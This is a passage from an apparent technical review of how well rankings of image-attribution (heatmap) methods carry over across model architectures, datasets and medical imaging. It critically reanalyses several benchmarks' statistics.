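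Test results are easiest to apply to other models when a method fails for a known reason. Grad-CAM's mistake on DiFull, for example, will recur in any network where the gradient varies strongly with position. A pass is harder to generalize, because a method that finds a bright watermark may still miss a subtle texture. A developer who suspects a particular fault can best test a method by planting a similar fault in a copy of their own model and checking whether the heatmaps reveal it.

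## Comparisons across model types

Most of the rankings in earlier sections come from one to three models, usually including a CNN such as ResNet-50. In their August 2026 preprint, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether such rankings hold for other model designs. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight trained models and scored the heatmaps for the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S. They found that the rankings agreed only weakly between models (mean rank correlation 0.35). In their published scores, most of the disagreement comes from two methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and from two models of the same family.

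### Boxes and masks

The figure of 0.35 comes from the Pointing Game, a localisation test. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap lies inside the object's box, here the smallest upright rectangle around the ImageNet-S mask. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point should hit about 59% of the time, and Nishankar and colleagues measured 61%.

They therefore added a stricter test, the Energy-Based Pointing Game. It uses the whole heatmap and the exact outline of the object:

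$$EBPG = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{mask}} A(p)}{\sum_{p} A(p)}$$

where $A(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, without its sign. For example, suppose an image has ten equal cells. The object fills two of them and its box covers six. A heatmap gives the object's cells 4 and 2, the other four cells in the box 1 each, and the remaining four 0.5 each. The peak is on the object, so the Pointing Game records a hit. The energy score is only $6/12 = 0.5$, because half of the attribution lies elsewhere.

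| Model | How it combines information across the image | Grad-CAM: peak in box | Grad-CAM: energy in mask | VarGrad: energy in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | attention within shifting windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a reduced set of patches | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
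| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution mixed with attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on four of the eight models in the box test and on five in the mask test. No method scored above 0.60 in the mask test.

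The box accounts for only part of the drop from 1.00 to 0.51, because the stricter test also uses the whole heatmap instead of the peak. Grad-CAM's map for Swin-B has only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so it could not follow an outline even if perfectly centred. A heatmap with a low energy score may also be accurate if the model used the background.

The reported sizes of the boxes and masks are hard to reconcile. On average, the masks cover 18% of the image and the boxes 59%, which suggests that a typical object fills less than a third of its box, whereas a disc would fill 79%. Thin objects, or one box around several separate objects, could explain part of the gap. ImageNet's own boxes, each around a single object, cover 35.8% of the image in the average class.

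A heatmap that spreads its attribution evenly scores the same as the mask size, so the mask size serves as a baseline. If objects filled 60% of boxes this large, the baseline would be about 0.35 instead of 0.18. Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 would then score below this baseline, and so would the saliency map on four of the transformers, where it scored 0.28 to 0.32.

### Agreement between the rankings

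Eight models give 28 pairs of rankings, each covering the eleven methods that run on every model. Nishankar and colleagues report the mean correlation across all pairs and the correlation for one pair, ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which is 0.17. The correlations below, calculated from their published scores, show how agreement between the rankings depends on the models and methods included.

| Pairs of models | Box test, 11 methods | Box test without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Mask test, 6 methods |
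|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 pairs | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 15 pairs without EfficientViT | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 12 pairs of an EfficientViT with another model | −0.02 | 0.53 | −0.19 |

Among the six models without linear attention, the rankings of explanation methods agree fairly well, and they agree more closely on the mask test. ResNet-50's ranking correlates at 0.82 with PVT-v2-B2's and 0.73 with Swin-B's. These figures don't support the general claim that CNN rankings fail on transformers. The correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is lower, at 0.48, mainly because Grad-CAM++ falls from near the top on ResNet-50 to last on ViT-B/16.

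Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87, so the other nine methods keep nearly the same order on these two very different models. Agreement was bound to rise because the two least consistent methods were left out after the results were known, but the size of the increase is still informative.

Nishankar and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48 for the mean correlation. Resampling the 28 pairs as if they were independent produces an interval of that width, but each model appears in seven pairs. Recalculating the mean with one model left out at a time gives a standard error of 0.15 and a wider interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.64. Leaving out EfficientViT-B1 alone raises the mean to 0.47.

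### Grad-CAM on linear attention

Grad-CAM had one of the two best hit rates on ResNet-50 but the worst on EfficientViT-B2, where it did worse than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT has a 7 by 7 feature map like Swin-B's, so the lack of a usable map does not explain the poor result. They also measured how much feature strength varied across the map by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. The ratio was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B, so EfficientViT's features were spread more evenly.

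Their explanation is that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which makes the features nearly uniform and causes the weighted sum of the maps to peak in the wrong place. They measured only the flatter features and the misplaced peaks. The causal link between them is a conjecture, and the flatness figures come from 20 images.

ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also mix information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and 1.00 on them, so global mixing can't be the whole explanation. Both linear-attention models are EfficientViTs, so the cause could be something else they share, such as their training or the layers between the feature map and the class score. To test whether linear attention is the cause, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether they use standard or linear attention.

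### Grad-CAM++ and global attention

Instead of simply averaging the gradient over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, Grad-CAM++ first weights each position $(i,j)$ by a ratio:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g_2}{2g_2 + g_3\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}}$$

where $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score at that position, and the sum covers all the values in the feature map. If $g_2$ is 1 and the second term in the denominator is 0, the weight is 0.5. If the second term is −1.9, the weight is 10, and at −2.1 it is −10. A tiny change in the image can thus reverse a very large weight.

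Nishankar and colleagues measured the instability of heatmaps with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap across three slightly altered copies of an image. In a check on 100 images, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both had a median of 0.18 on Swin-B. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a median of 0.24, while Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03 and reached 523 on one image. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

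They attribute this to global attention, arguing that when every patch influences every other, the sum in the denominator has many terms with different signs and often comes close to zero, while attention within windows leaves only a few terms. The formula does not quite support this, because the sum runs over every position in the feature map whatever kind of attention the model uses, and $g_3$ is the same in each term. Global attention may still affect the derivatives themselves, but they did not report the denominators, which would have tested their explanation directly.

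The software also made a large difference. Grad-CAM had an average Max-Sensitivity of 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main run, but 0.27 in the check, which used a different implementation. This sevenfold change for the same model and method is larger than many of the differences between models. The hit rate of 0.80 for Grad-CAM++ on MaxViT-S in the main run is also hard to reconcile with 78 unusable maps out of 100.

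VarGrad's average Max-Sensitivity was 0.86 on PVT-v2-B2 and 73.5 on Swin-B, though a few images account for most of the Swin-B average. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that noise makes patches near the edge of a window cross into the next window. This seems unlikely, since noise changes a patch's contents but not its position.

### Agreement on the other metrics

The benchmark has five metrics besides computing time and the mask test. Nishankar and colleagues used the Friedman test on each to find out whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across the eight models. Its statistic $\chi^2$ also gives the mean rank correlation between the models, apart from small effects of ties:

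$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

with $k = 11$ methods and $N = 8$ models. For the Pointing Game, $\chi^2$ is 34.6, and the formula gives the reported 0.35. The table applies it to all five metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Friedman test, p | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | how concentrated the heatmap is | < 0.0001 | 0.74 |
| Max-Sensitivity | how much the heatmap changes with the image | < 0.0001 | 0.38 |
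| Pointing Game | whether the peak lies in the box | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | whether hiding higher-scoring pixels has more effect | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | the same, with random sets of pixels | 0.57 | −0.02 |

The high agreement on sparseness means little, since LIME had the most concentrated heatmaps on all but one model largely because it scores whole superpixels instead of single pixels. The result for the Faithfulness Estimate is not quite significant after correcting for tests of five metrics ($p = 0.055$), and Nishankar and colleagues call it inconclusive.

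Faithfulness Correlation did not separate the methods. For each image, the test hides a random set of 224 pixels, adds up their attributions and records the fall in the model's output. It repeats this 20 times and computes the correlation between the sums and the falls. Each set is under half a percent of the image, so the output probably hardly changes. The correlations for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, the same as for unrelated lists of 20 numbers ($1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$), so the scores look like noise.

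This failure occurred in one setup, with few repetitions and very small sets, so it doesn't show that faithfulness is impossible to measure. IDSDS and SaCo, which hide larger regions, did distinguish between explanation methods. The benchmark also dropped the sign of every attribution before scoring, which had worsened Integrated Gradients' results in the IDSDS test.

A removal test may also behave differently on different types of model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares nine ways of filling in the hidden pixels and reports that the choice of fill affected the insertion test's ranking of explanation methods much more for a ViT than for a ResNet-50. A difference in ranking between the two models could therefore come partly from the test.

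### Irregularities in the benchmark

If Faithfulness Correlation is pure noise, its averages over 1,000 images should be close to zero. Their standard error would be $0.234/\sqrt{1000} = 0.007$, so nearly all of the 90 averages should lie between −0.02 and 0.02, but they range from −0.072 to 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues compare the averages with the spread of single images, which is about 30 times larger than the standard error, and conclude that all the averages lie within the noise.

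The methods may really differ on this metric, but rank in a different order on each model. Alternatively, the averages may cover fewer than 1,000 images. With about 56 images per average, chance alone would produce the observed spread. The hit rates on five of the models had already suggested a similar number, because almost all of them are multiples of 0.02. Neither pattern proves that fewer images were used, but both are hard to explain with 1,000.

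The Gradient SHAP row also looks odd. All 14 of its Max-Sensitivity and sparseness values on the seven transformer-type models end in a zero at the third decimal place, unlike those of the other methods. The values may have been rounded or may come from a separate run.

The raw results would probably settle these questions. According to the abstract, the code is available, but according to a footnote, the code and per-image results will be released only after the paper is accepted for publication. The main results also come from a single random seed, which matters most for the methods and metrics that use random noise.

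### Gradients in transformers

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) explains more precisely why gradient methods do worse on transformers. In a classical CNN, multiplying each input and each constant term by its gradient and summing the products gives exactly the model's output. Two common operations in transformers break this equality.

Two operations in vision transformers can make the sum of the inputs times their gradients differ from the output. The first is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) give the same result. Because scaling the list has no effect, the products of inputs and gradients sum to zero, even though the layer passes on useful information. The second is multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention does this when it multiplies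 its weights by the contents of the patches. In the simple case of $x \times x$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9 but the input times the gradient is 18.

The correction treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing gradients, and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It was tested on ViT-L with FullGrad+, which adds up gradient-based products over all layers. In a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, where higher scores are better, the correction raised the score from 45.1 to 62.4.

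On another transformer, EVA2-S, the fully corrected method scored 71.7. It scored 49.9 without the part for layer normalisation and 65.2 without the part for attention. The correction also helped on MLP-Mixer, a model with no attention. These results are better evidence about causes than the benchmark, because Mehri and colleagues changed one component at a time. They suggest that attention is not the main source of the problem for gradient methods.

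The correction also made the top-ranked method more consistent across models. Three uncorrected methods each ranked first on at least one of the seven transformers, whereas with the correction, FullGrad+ ranked first on six. The result comes from the inventors of the correction and relies on a deletion test, so it needs an independent check.

Methods built on attention rollout can fail because they multiply small numbers from layer to layer. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that one of these methods, ALTI-Rollout, produced almost empty heatmaps on a ViT-Base and scored worse than random, but was competitive on the larger EVA model. GlobEnc-Rollout had the problem on EVA but not on the ViT-Base.

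### Size and training within one family

The models in the benchmark differ in size and training as well as design. They have between 9 and 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of size and design.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared models of different sizes within the same family. Part of their study uses greyscale photographs of cats and dogs, each paired with a mask. They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets from scratch, each with three random seeds, and fine-tuned two sizes of ViT. For each heatmap, they selected the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains, and measured the share that fell inside the mask. Randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.30.

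| Model | Parameters (millions) | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.368 | 0.347 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.411 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.383 | 0.357 | 0.352 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.368 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.313 | 0.350 | 0.343 |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.315 | 0.328 | 0.320 |

Size had no consistent effect on the scores. The five methods, which also include Gradient SHAP and a method that shuffles patches between images, ranked in the same order on five of the seven CNNs trained from scratch. On the other two, only methods whose scores differed by about 0.001 changed places. Grad-CAM came first on all seven CNNs and last on both ViTs. On ViT-B/16, the other four methods kept the same order as on the CNNs. As in the larger benchmark, a CAM method accounts for most of the change in ranking.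 However, most scores are only slightly better than chance.

Grad-CAM's poor results on the ViTs may come from the choice of layer. Cedro and Chlebus describe reading its maps after the last transformer block, where the patch tokens receive no gradient if the model computes its class score from the class token alone. Nishankar and colleagues, who read the maps one step earlier, found that Grad-CAM was the best localiser on ViT-B/16 in both the box and mask tests.

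Training can change how explanation methods rank even when the model architecture stays the same. In Cedro and Chlebus's comparison of five methods, the shuffling method came last on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch but second on one pretrained on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.1, though the gaps between the lower-ranked methods are small.

The scores from *LibraGrad* support this. On the deletion test, the rankings of 14 uncorrected methods on ViT-B and ViT-L have a correlation of 0.71. Across six transformers with standard attention and a class token (ViT-L, EVA2-S, BEiT2-L, FlexiViT-L, CLIP-H and DeiT3-H), the mean correlation is only 0.39. These six models share a basic design but differ in training, size and some layers. Their rankings agree about as little as those of the eight designs in the benchmark, so a label such as "vision transformer" is a poor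 guide to which method will do well.

Rankings sometimes differ even between similar models. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked fifth of the 14 methods on ViT-B but last on ViT-L, where it did worse than random heatmaps. The heatmaps can differ too. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares the ten highest-scoring features in ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge. Of all the features selected for either model in a pair, between 6% and 21% were shared, or roughly one to three of each model's ten.

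### Eight models, not 1,000 images

The amount of evidence the benchmark provides depends on the claim. Each image is a separate observation if the claim is about one particular ResNet-50, but if it is about CNNs or transformers in general, each model is one observation. The benchmark has eight models, with one CNN and at most two of any other type.

The standard error of an average difference between two methods shows why extra images cannot make up for this. With $M$ models and $n$ images for each,

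$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{Mn}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the difference between models and $\sigma_i$ its spread between images. More images shrink only the second term. The formula treats the images for each model as separate samples. The benchmark used the same ones for every model, which makes the second term somewhat larger but still small.

The benchmark gives no basis for predicting whether Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad will localise better on a new model. Grad-CAM's hit rate minus SmoothGrad's is 0.01, 0.08, 0.21, −0.08, 0.30, 0.08, −0.22 and −0.37 for the eight models from ResNet-50 to EfficientViT-B2, in the order of the first table. These differences average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the standard error is $0.22/\sqrt{8} = 0.08$ and the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.19. Sampling 1,000 images contributes only about 0.01 to the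 standard error, so using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would leave the interval almost unchanged. Halving its width would take about 32 models.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the eight models as a random sample. Nishankar and colleagues chose them to cover different designs, and two are closely related. They do recognise the underlying problem. With eight models, two methods' average ranks must differ by 5.34, nearly half the scale, to be significantly different in their follow-up test. SmoothGrad had the best average rank on the Pointing Game, at 2.94, but was significantly better than only two methods, the saliency map and Input × Gradient.

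Some other studies found more stability. In the IDSDS test, the ranking stayed fairly similar on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but that comparison covers only three models, even fewer than the earlier eight. *Less is More* (2025) adds state-space image models, a type missing from the benchmark. On two such models, the paper's own attribution method had insertion scores 30.0% and 25.3% better than those of RISE. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images for each model, but it still provides evidence about only two models.

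A stronger benchmark would use several models of each type, with different sizes and training, and test each model on fewer images. Grad-CAM and most of the gradient methods are fast enough to test on dozens of public models. Researchers could then compare the variation between types with the variation within a type, which isn't possible for most types in the current benchmark because it includes only one model of each.

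## Comparisons across image datasets and fields

A ranking of explanation methods can also change with the images, even when the model designs stay the same. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, a large benchmark that includes ImageNet, satellite images, retinal scans and two kinds of 3D data. They conclude that rankings usually carry over between similar datasets. Their published scores support this fairly well for satellite images, less well for retinal scans and not at all for 3D point clouds.

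### The design of LATEC

LATEC covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. Its satellite images come from RESISC45, which has 45 scene classes, such as "runway". Its retinal scans are cross-sections made by optical coherence tomography (OCT) and have four classes. Its 3D data consist of three sets of small medical scans and three sets of point clouds, which describe an object by the coordinates of points. For images, it uses the models ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer DeiT.

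Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, mostly by removing parts of the input. Six measure robustness, meaning how little the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. The other three measure complexity, or how widely the heatmap spreads its attribution. Klein and colleagues combine the scores in four steps:

1. For each combination of dataset, model, method and metric, score 50 heatmaps, rescale the scores and take the median.
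2. Average the medians over the datasets and models for one type of data, such as images.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. Average each method's ranks over the metrics for one criterion, and report the standard deviation of those ranks next to the average.

The medians limit the influence of a few extreme images, and the ranks make metrics with different units comparable. But the ranks also hide differences between datasets, so the separate rankings that Klein and colleagues publish for each dataset are more useful for judging whether results transfer.

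### Disagreement between the metrics

A method's average rank can hide strong disagreement between metrics. On images, a method that combines attention with LRP had an average faithfulness rank of 7.5. It came first on three of the eleven metrics, including ROAD, but sixteenth or seventeenth on three others. Occlusion came third on a metric that hides whole regions, much as Occlusion itself does, but fifteenth on deletion, which removes pixels in small batches.

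For a ResNet-50, the eleven metrics' ranks for a given method had a standard deviation of 3.35 on average. Random ranks for 14 methods would have one of about 4.0, so the metrics agreed only a little better than chance. They disagreed about as much on satellite images and retinal scans as on ImageNet. Klein and colleagues also tested, for each method, whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ones. For faithfulness, they did in 44% of cases, ranging from none for Occlusion to all for Gradient SHAP (called Expected Gradients in LATEC).

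Klein and colleagues respond by using many metrics and reporting the spread. In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) found little or no correlation between metrics for the same criterion on a ViT, and argued that averaging them is unfounded. This is a serious objection to LATEC's last step, because if two metrics measure different things, a middling average may describe neither. The average is still usable for the narrower purpose of checking whether the same set of metrics gives similar results on different data.

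### Photographs, satellite images and retinal scans

The table gives each method's average faithfulness rank over the eleven metrics and three models, rounded to whole numbers. Lower ranks are better. The three attention methods, marked with an asterisk, run only on DeiT.

| Method | ImageNet | Satellite | Retinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Score-CAM | 6 | 8 | 8 |
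| Grad-CAM | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Attention with LRP* | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Saliency map | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepLIFT | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Input × Gradient | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Attention rollout* | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Last-layer attention* | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| LIME | 13 | 13 | 14 |
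| LRP | 13 | 13 | 10 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, and DeepLIFT SHAP combines this with Shapley values. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME that estimates Shapley values. Score-CAM weights feature maps by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients.

Four methods, including Gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM, tie for first place on ImageNet. Gradient SHAP is also first on the other two datasets, but Grad-CAM ranks in the lower half on satellite images. Ranking first on ImageNet therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank on other datasets. The rank correlations below, calculated from the rounded averages, show how closely the other datasets' rankings match ImageNet's.

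| Criterion | ImageNet and satellite | ImageNet and retinal |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Faithfulness without LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robustness | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Complexity | 0.97 | 0.72 |

On every criterion, results on satellite images are closer to those on ImageNet than results on retinal scans are. Much of the agreement on faithfulness comes from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which do badly on all three datasets. Klein and colleagues describe the differences between datasets as minor, which seems to understate how much the retinal scan results differ.

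Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The averages have standard errors of roughly one to two positions, and many methods are closer together than that. The test settings also differed between datasets. For the insertion test, Klein and colleagues set the blur strength to 5 on ImageNet, 40 on satellite images and 120 on retinal scans. They tuned such settings when a metric barely separated the methods. This is reasonable within one dataset, but it makes it harder to tell whether the images or the settings changed the ranking. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also reports that different settings can produce different rankings, based on tests of eight methods on six model designs and four image datasets.

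### Volumes and point clouds

The average faithfulness ranks on the 3D medical scans have a correlation of 0.60 with those on images. Grad-CAM ranked much worse on scans than on images, averaging 12.8 instead of 8.0. Klein and colleagues attribute this to its coarse, blocky heatmaps in three dimensions.

In the scan results, three of the faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which largely follows the row order of the published table. The metrics likely gave every method the same score or an invalid one, so the software sorted the methods by position. Leaving these three metrics out of the scan averages raises the correlation with images to 0.69.

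The correlation between point clouds and images is −0.09 across the 14 methods that run on both. LIME ranked last on images but first on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend Gradient SHAP as a first choice because it is consistently among the most faithful methods, but it tied for eighth on point clouds.

LIME's reversal may be partly due to its settings. LATEC divided each image into 196 patches but gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten altered copies, far too few to estimate 196 separate effects. This cannot be the whole explanation, because point clouds had even more parts and the same ten copies. Klein and colleagues also fitted LIME's linear model with lasso regression for images but ridge regression for point clouds. When data are scarce, lasso sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves most patches without a score, while ridge spreads the weight over many parts. A fair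 comparison would need more altered copies and the same regression for both types of data.

### Images and text

An earlier benchmark, *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), applied the same faithfulness metrics to images and text. It used 5,000 ImageNet validation images, five per class, and a collection of film reviews that language models classify as positive or negative. The two tests differ in data, task and models, so a difference in rankings could not be traced to the data alone.

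The metrics disagree even before the data change. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Heatmap | Highest-scoring parts removed first (higher is better) | Gap between the two removal orders (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Planted patch (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
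| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

The second column of scores compares removing the highest-scoring parts first with removing the lowest-scoring parts first. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of random changes to the image. Each of the three real methods ranks first on at least one metric. Grad-CAM and random pixels score almost the same on the first metric, and the planted patch is so easy to find that the test using it cannot rank the real methods.

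M4's fifth metric compares a heatmap with the average heatmap from several models, so methods score higher when their heatmaps agree across models. But if two models use different evidence, faithful heatmaps for them should differ, which makes the metric a doubtful basis for judging transfer.

### Chest X-rays

Errors in heatmaps matter more in medicine, where a doctor may use a heatmap to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. The classifiers were CNNs that detected ten findings, such as a collapsed area of lung, fluid around the lungs, or a medical device.

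Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others outlined the findings independently. Saporta and colleagues could then ask whether heatmaps matched the reference as well as other radiologists did. They turned each heatmap into an outlined region and measured its overlap with the reference region:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ is the region from the heatmap and $B$ the reference. They also used the Pointing Game, with the reference region as the target. In one example, a heatmap for fluid around the lungs scored a hit with an overlap of only 0.078.

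Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

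These figures are fairly favourable to the heatmaps. They come from groups of 30 networks, using the best combination of method and model, and cover only X-rays where the classifier correctly detected the finding. The best single network had lower overlap than the group for all ten findings.

The classifiers detected medical devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault, so the results do not show how faithful the heatmaps were. Either way, the heatmap is unreliable for a doctor who expects it to point to the finding.

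Grad-CAM was also one of the two best localisers on ResNet-50 in Nishankar and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark. It therefore ranked near the top on both ImageNet and X-rays, at least on CNNs, but on X-rays it was still less accurate than a radiologist.

A removal test on chest X-rays ranked the methods very differently. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) used a test much like insertion, on which a random mask scored 0.683. Only Integrated Gradients (0.711) and a variant, Guided Integrated Gradients (0.735), scored higher, while Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and Score-CAM 0.491. The paper advises caution with the metric because the Grad-CAM heatmaps looked more focused and easier to interpret, which makes them more plausible but does not show that they were more faithful. The random mask's high score is a better reason for caution.

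Newer work has not settled how to evaluate medical heatmaps. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, found only a few systematic comparisons for other medical problems. *Saliency-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with several annotated datasets, evaluates heatmaps by whether they highlight the regions that influence the model and match human reasoning. When a model relies on the wrong cue, and a doctor most needs a warning, these two aims conflict.

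### Differences that could prevent transfer

The most direct evidence concerns small targets. ImageNet objects fill about a third of the image in the average class, while a lung lesion may fill a tiny part of an X-ray. If a heatmap highlights a whole cell of Grad-CAM's grid and the lesion fills a quarter of that cell, the overlap is at most 0.25 even if it is the right cell. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was larger for smaller findings and for more complex shapes. This is a correlation across findings in one dataset, since nobody varied the size of a lesion while keeping everything else the same.

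The evidence is mixed on whether diffuse targets, which have no clear edge, are a problem. Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the radiologists did for consolidation and for collapsed areas of lung, perhaps because these areas are large and radiologists disagree about their borders. Diffuse targets may cause more difficulty for removal tests. If the evidence is spread over the whole lung, a random mask will reveal some of it, which could explain the random mask's high score in the X-ray test, although the paper did not test this. Some tasks have no target to outline. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* deals with models that assess the quality of a scan, and poor quality can affect the entire image.

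The number of classes affects the metrics. Klein and colleagues point out that once an image is unrecognisable, a classifier's predicted probability tends towards 0.5 with two classes and towards zero with 1,000. Removal scores from the two kinds of task are therefore not comparable, even if the ranking within each task is sound. Another LATEC metric checks whether images with similar heatmaps get the same predicted class. This works with four classes, but a sample of 50 or 100 ImageNet images will rarely contain several from the same class. LATEC's rankings on the four-class retinal scans agreed less with its ImageNet rankings than those on the 45-class satellite images did, but these datasets differ in many other ways, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

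An X-ray can also show several findings. An ImageNet classifier divides probability among its classes, while the X-ray networks produced a separate probability for each finding. Saporta and colleagues trained only networks that score findings separately, so their study did not test whether this difference changes the ranking of methods. Their preprint did report a larger localisation gap when the same finding appeared in several places. The abstract of the published version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions small size and complex shape but not this result.

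Fine texture may explain why Grad-CAM does worse on satellite images. A forest in a satellite image has no single outline, so a model may recognize it by a pattern repeated across the picture, which a coarse heatmap would describe poorly. However, LATEC did not test whether its models relied on texture.

Many classifiers in other fields start from ImageNet weights and then train on new images. ImageNet results on explanation methods could transfer better to these classifiers because they keep some of the original filters, or worse if their later layers change more than their earlier ones. Cedro and Chlebus compared networks with and without ImageNet pretraining and found that the starting weights can change the ranking of explanation methods. However, their comparison used images of cats and dogs, and LATEC did not vary the starting weights.

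### ImageNet as a first screen

People often argue for testing on ImageNet first because it takes few resources and because a method that fails on ordinary photographs with well-studied models is unlikely to be trustworthy on harder images. LATEC's results can be used to check the second claim. The four methods with the worst faithfulness ranks on ImageNet, which were LIME, LRP, Kernel SHAP and last-layer attention, were also the four worst on satellite images. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of the same four methods ranking worst on both would be 1 in 2,380.

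On retinal scans, the screen would have worked less well. LIME and Kernel SHAP were still the two worst methods, but LRP rose to the middle of the lower half and last-layer attention tied for second place. Last-layer attention's average rank improved from 12 to 7, but this change is only about twice its standard error and comes from a single model, so it may not be real. On point clouds, the screen would have rejected LIME, which was the best method there.

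The data therefore support using ImageNet to screen methods for similar images, with two reservations. First, LIME and Kernel SHAP may have failed because of their settings, in which case the screen consistently ruled out a poor configuration, not necessarily a poor method. Second, a low rank is a weaker reason to reject a method than a failure with a known cause. A heatmap that barely changes when the network's weights are random is a good reason to retest the method on the new model before relying on it. But someone working with retinal scans would do better to retest a method on their own images than to reject it for ranking thirteenth of 17 on an average of conflicting metrics.

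## How much of Kinetics-400 can be recognised without motion

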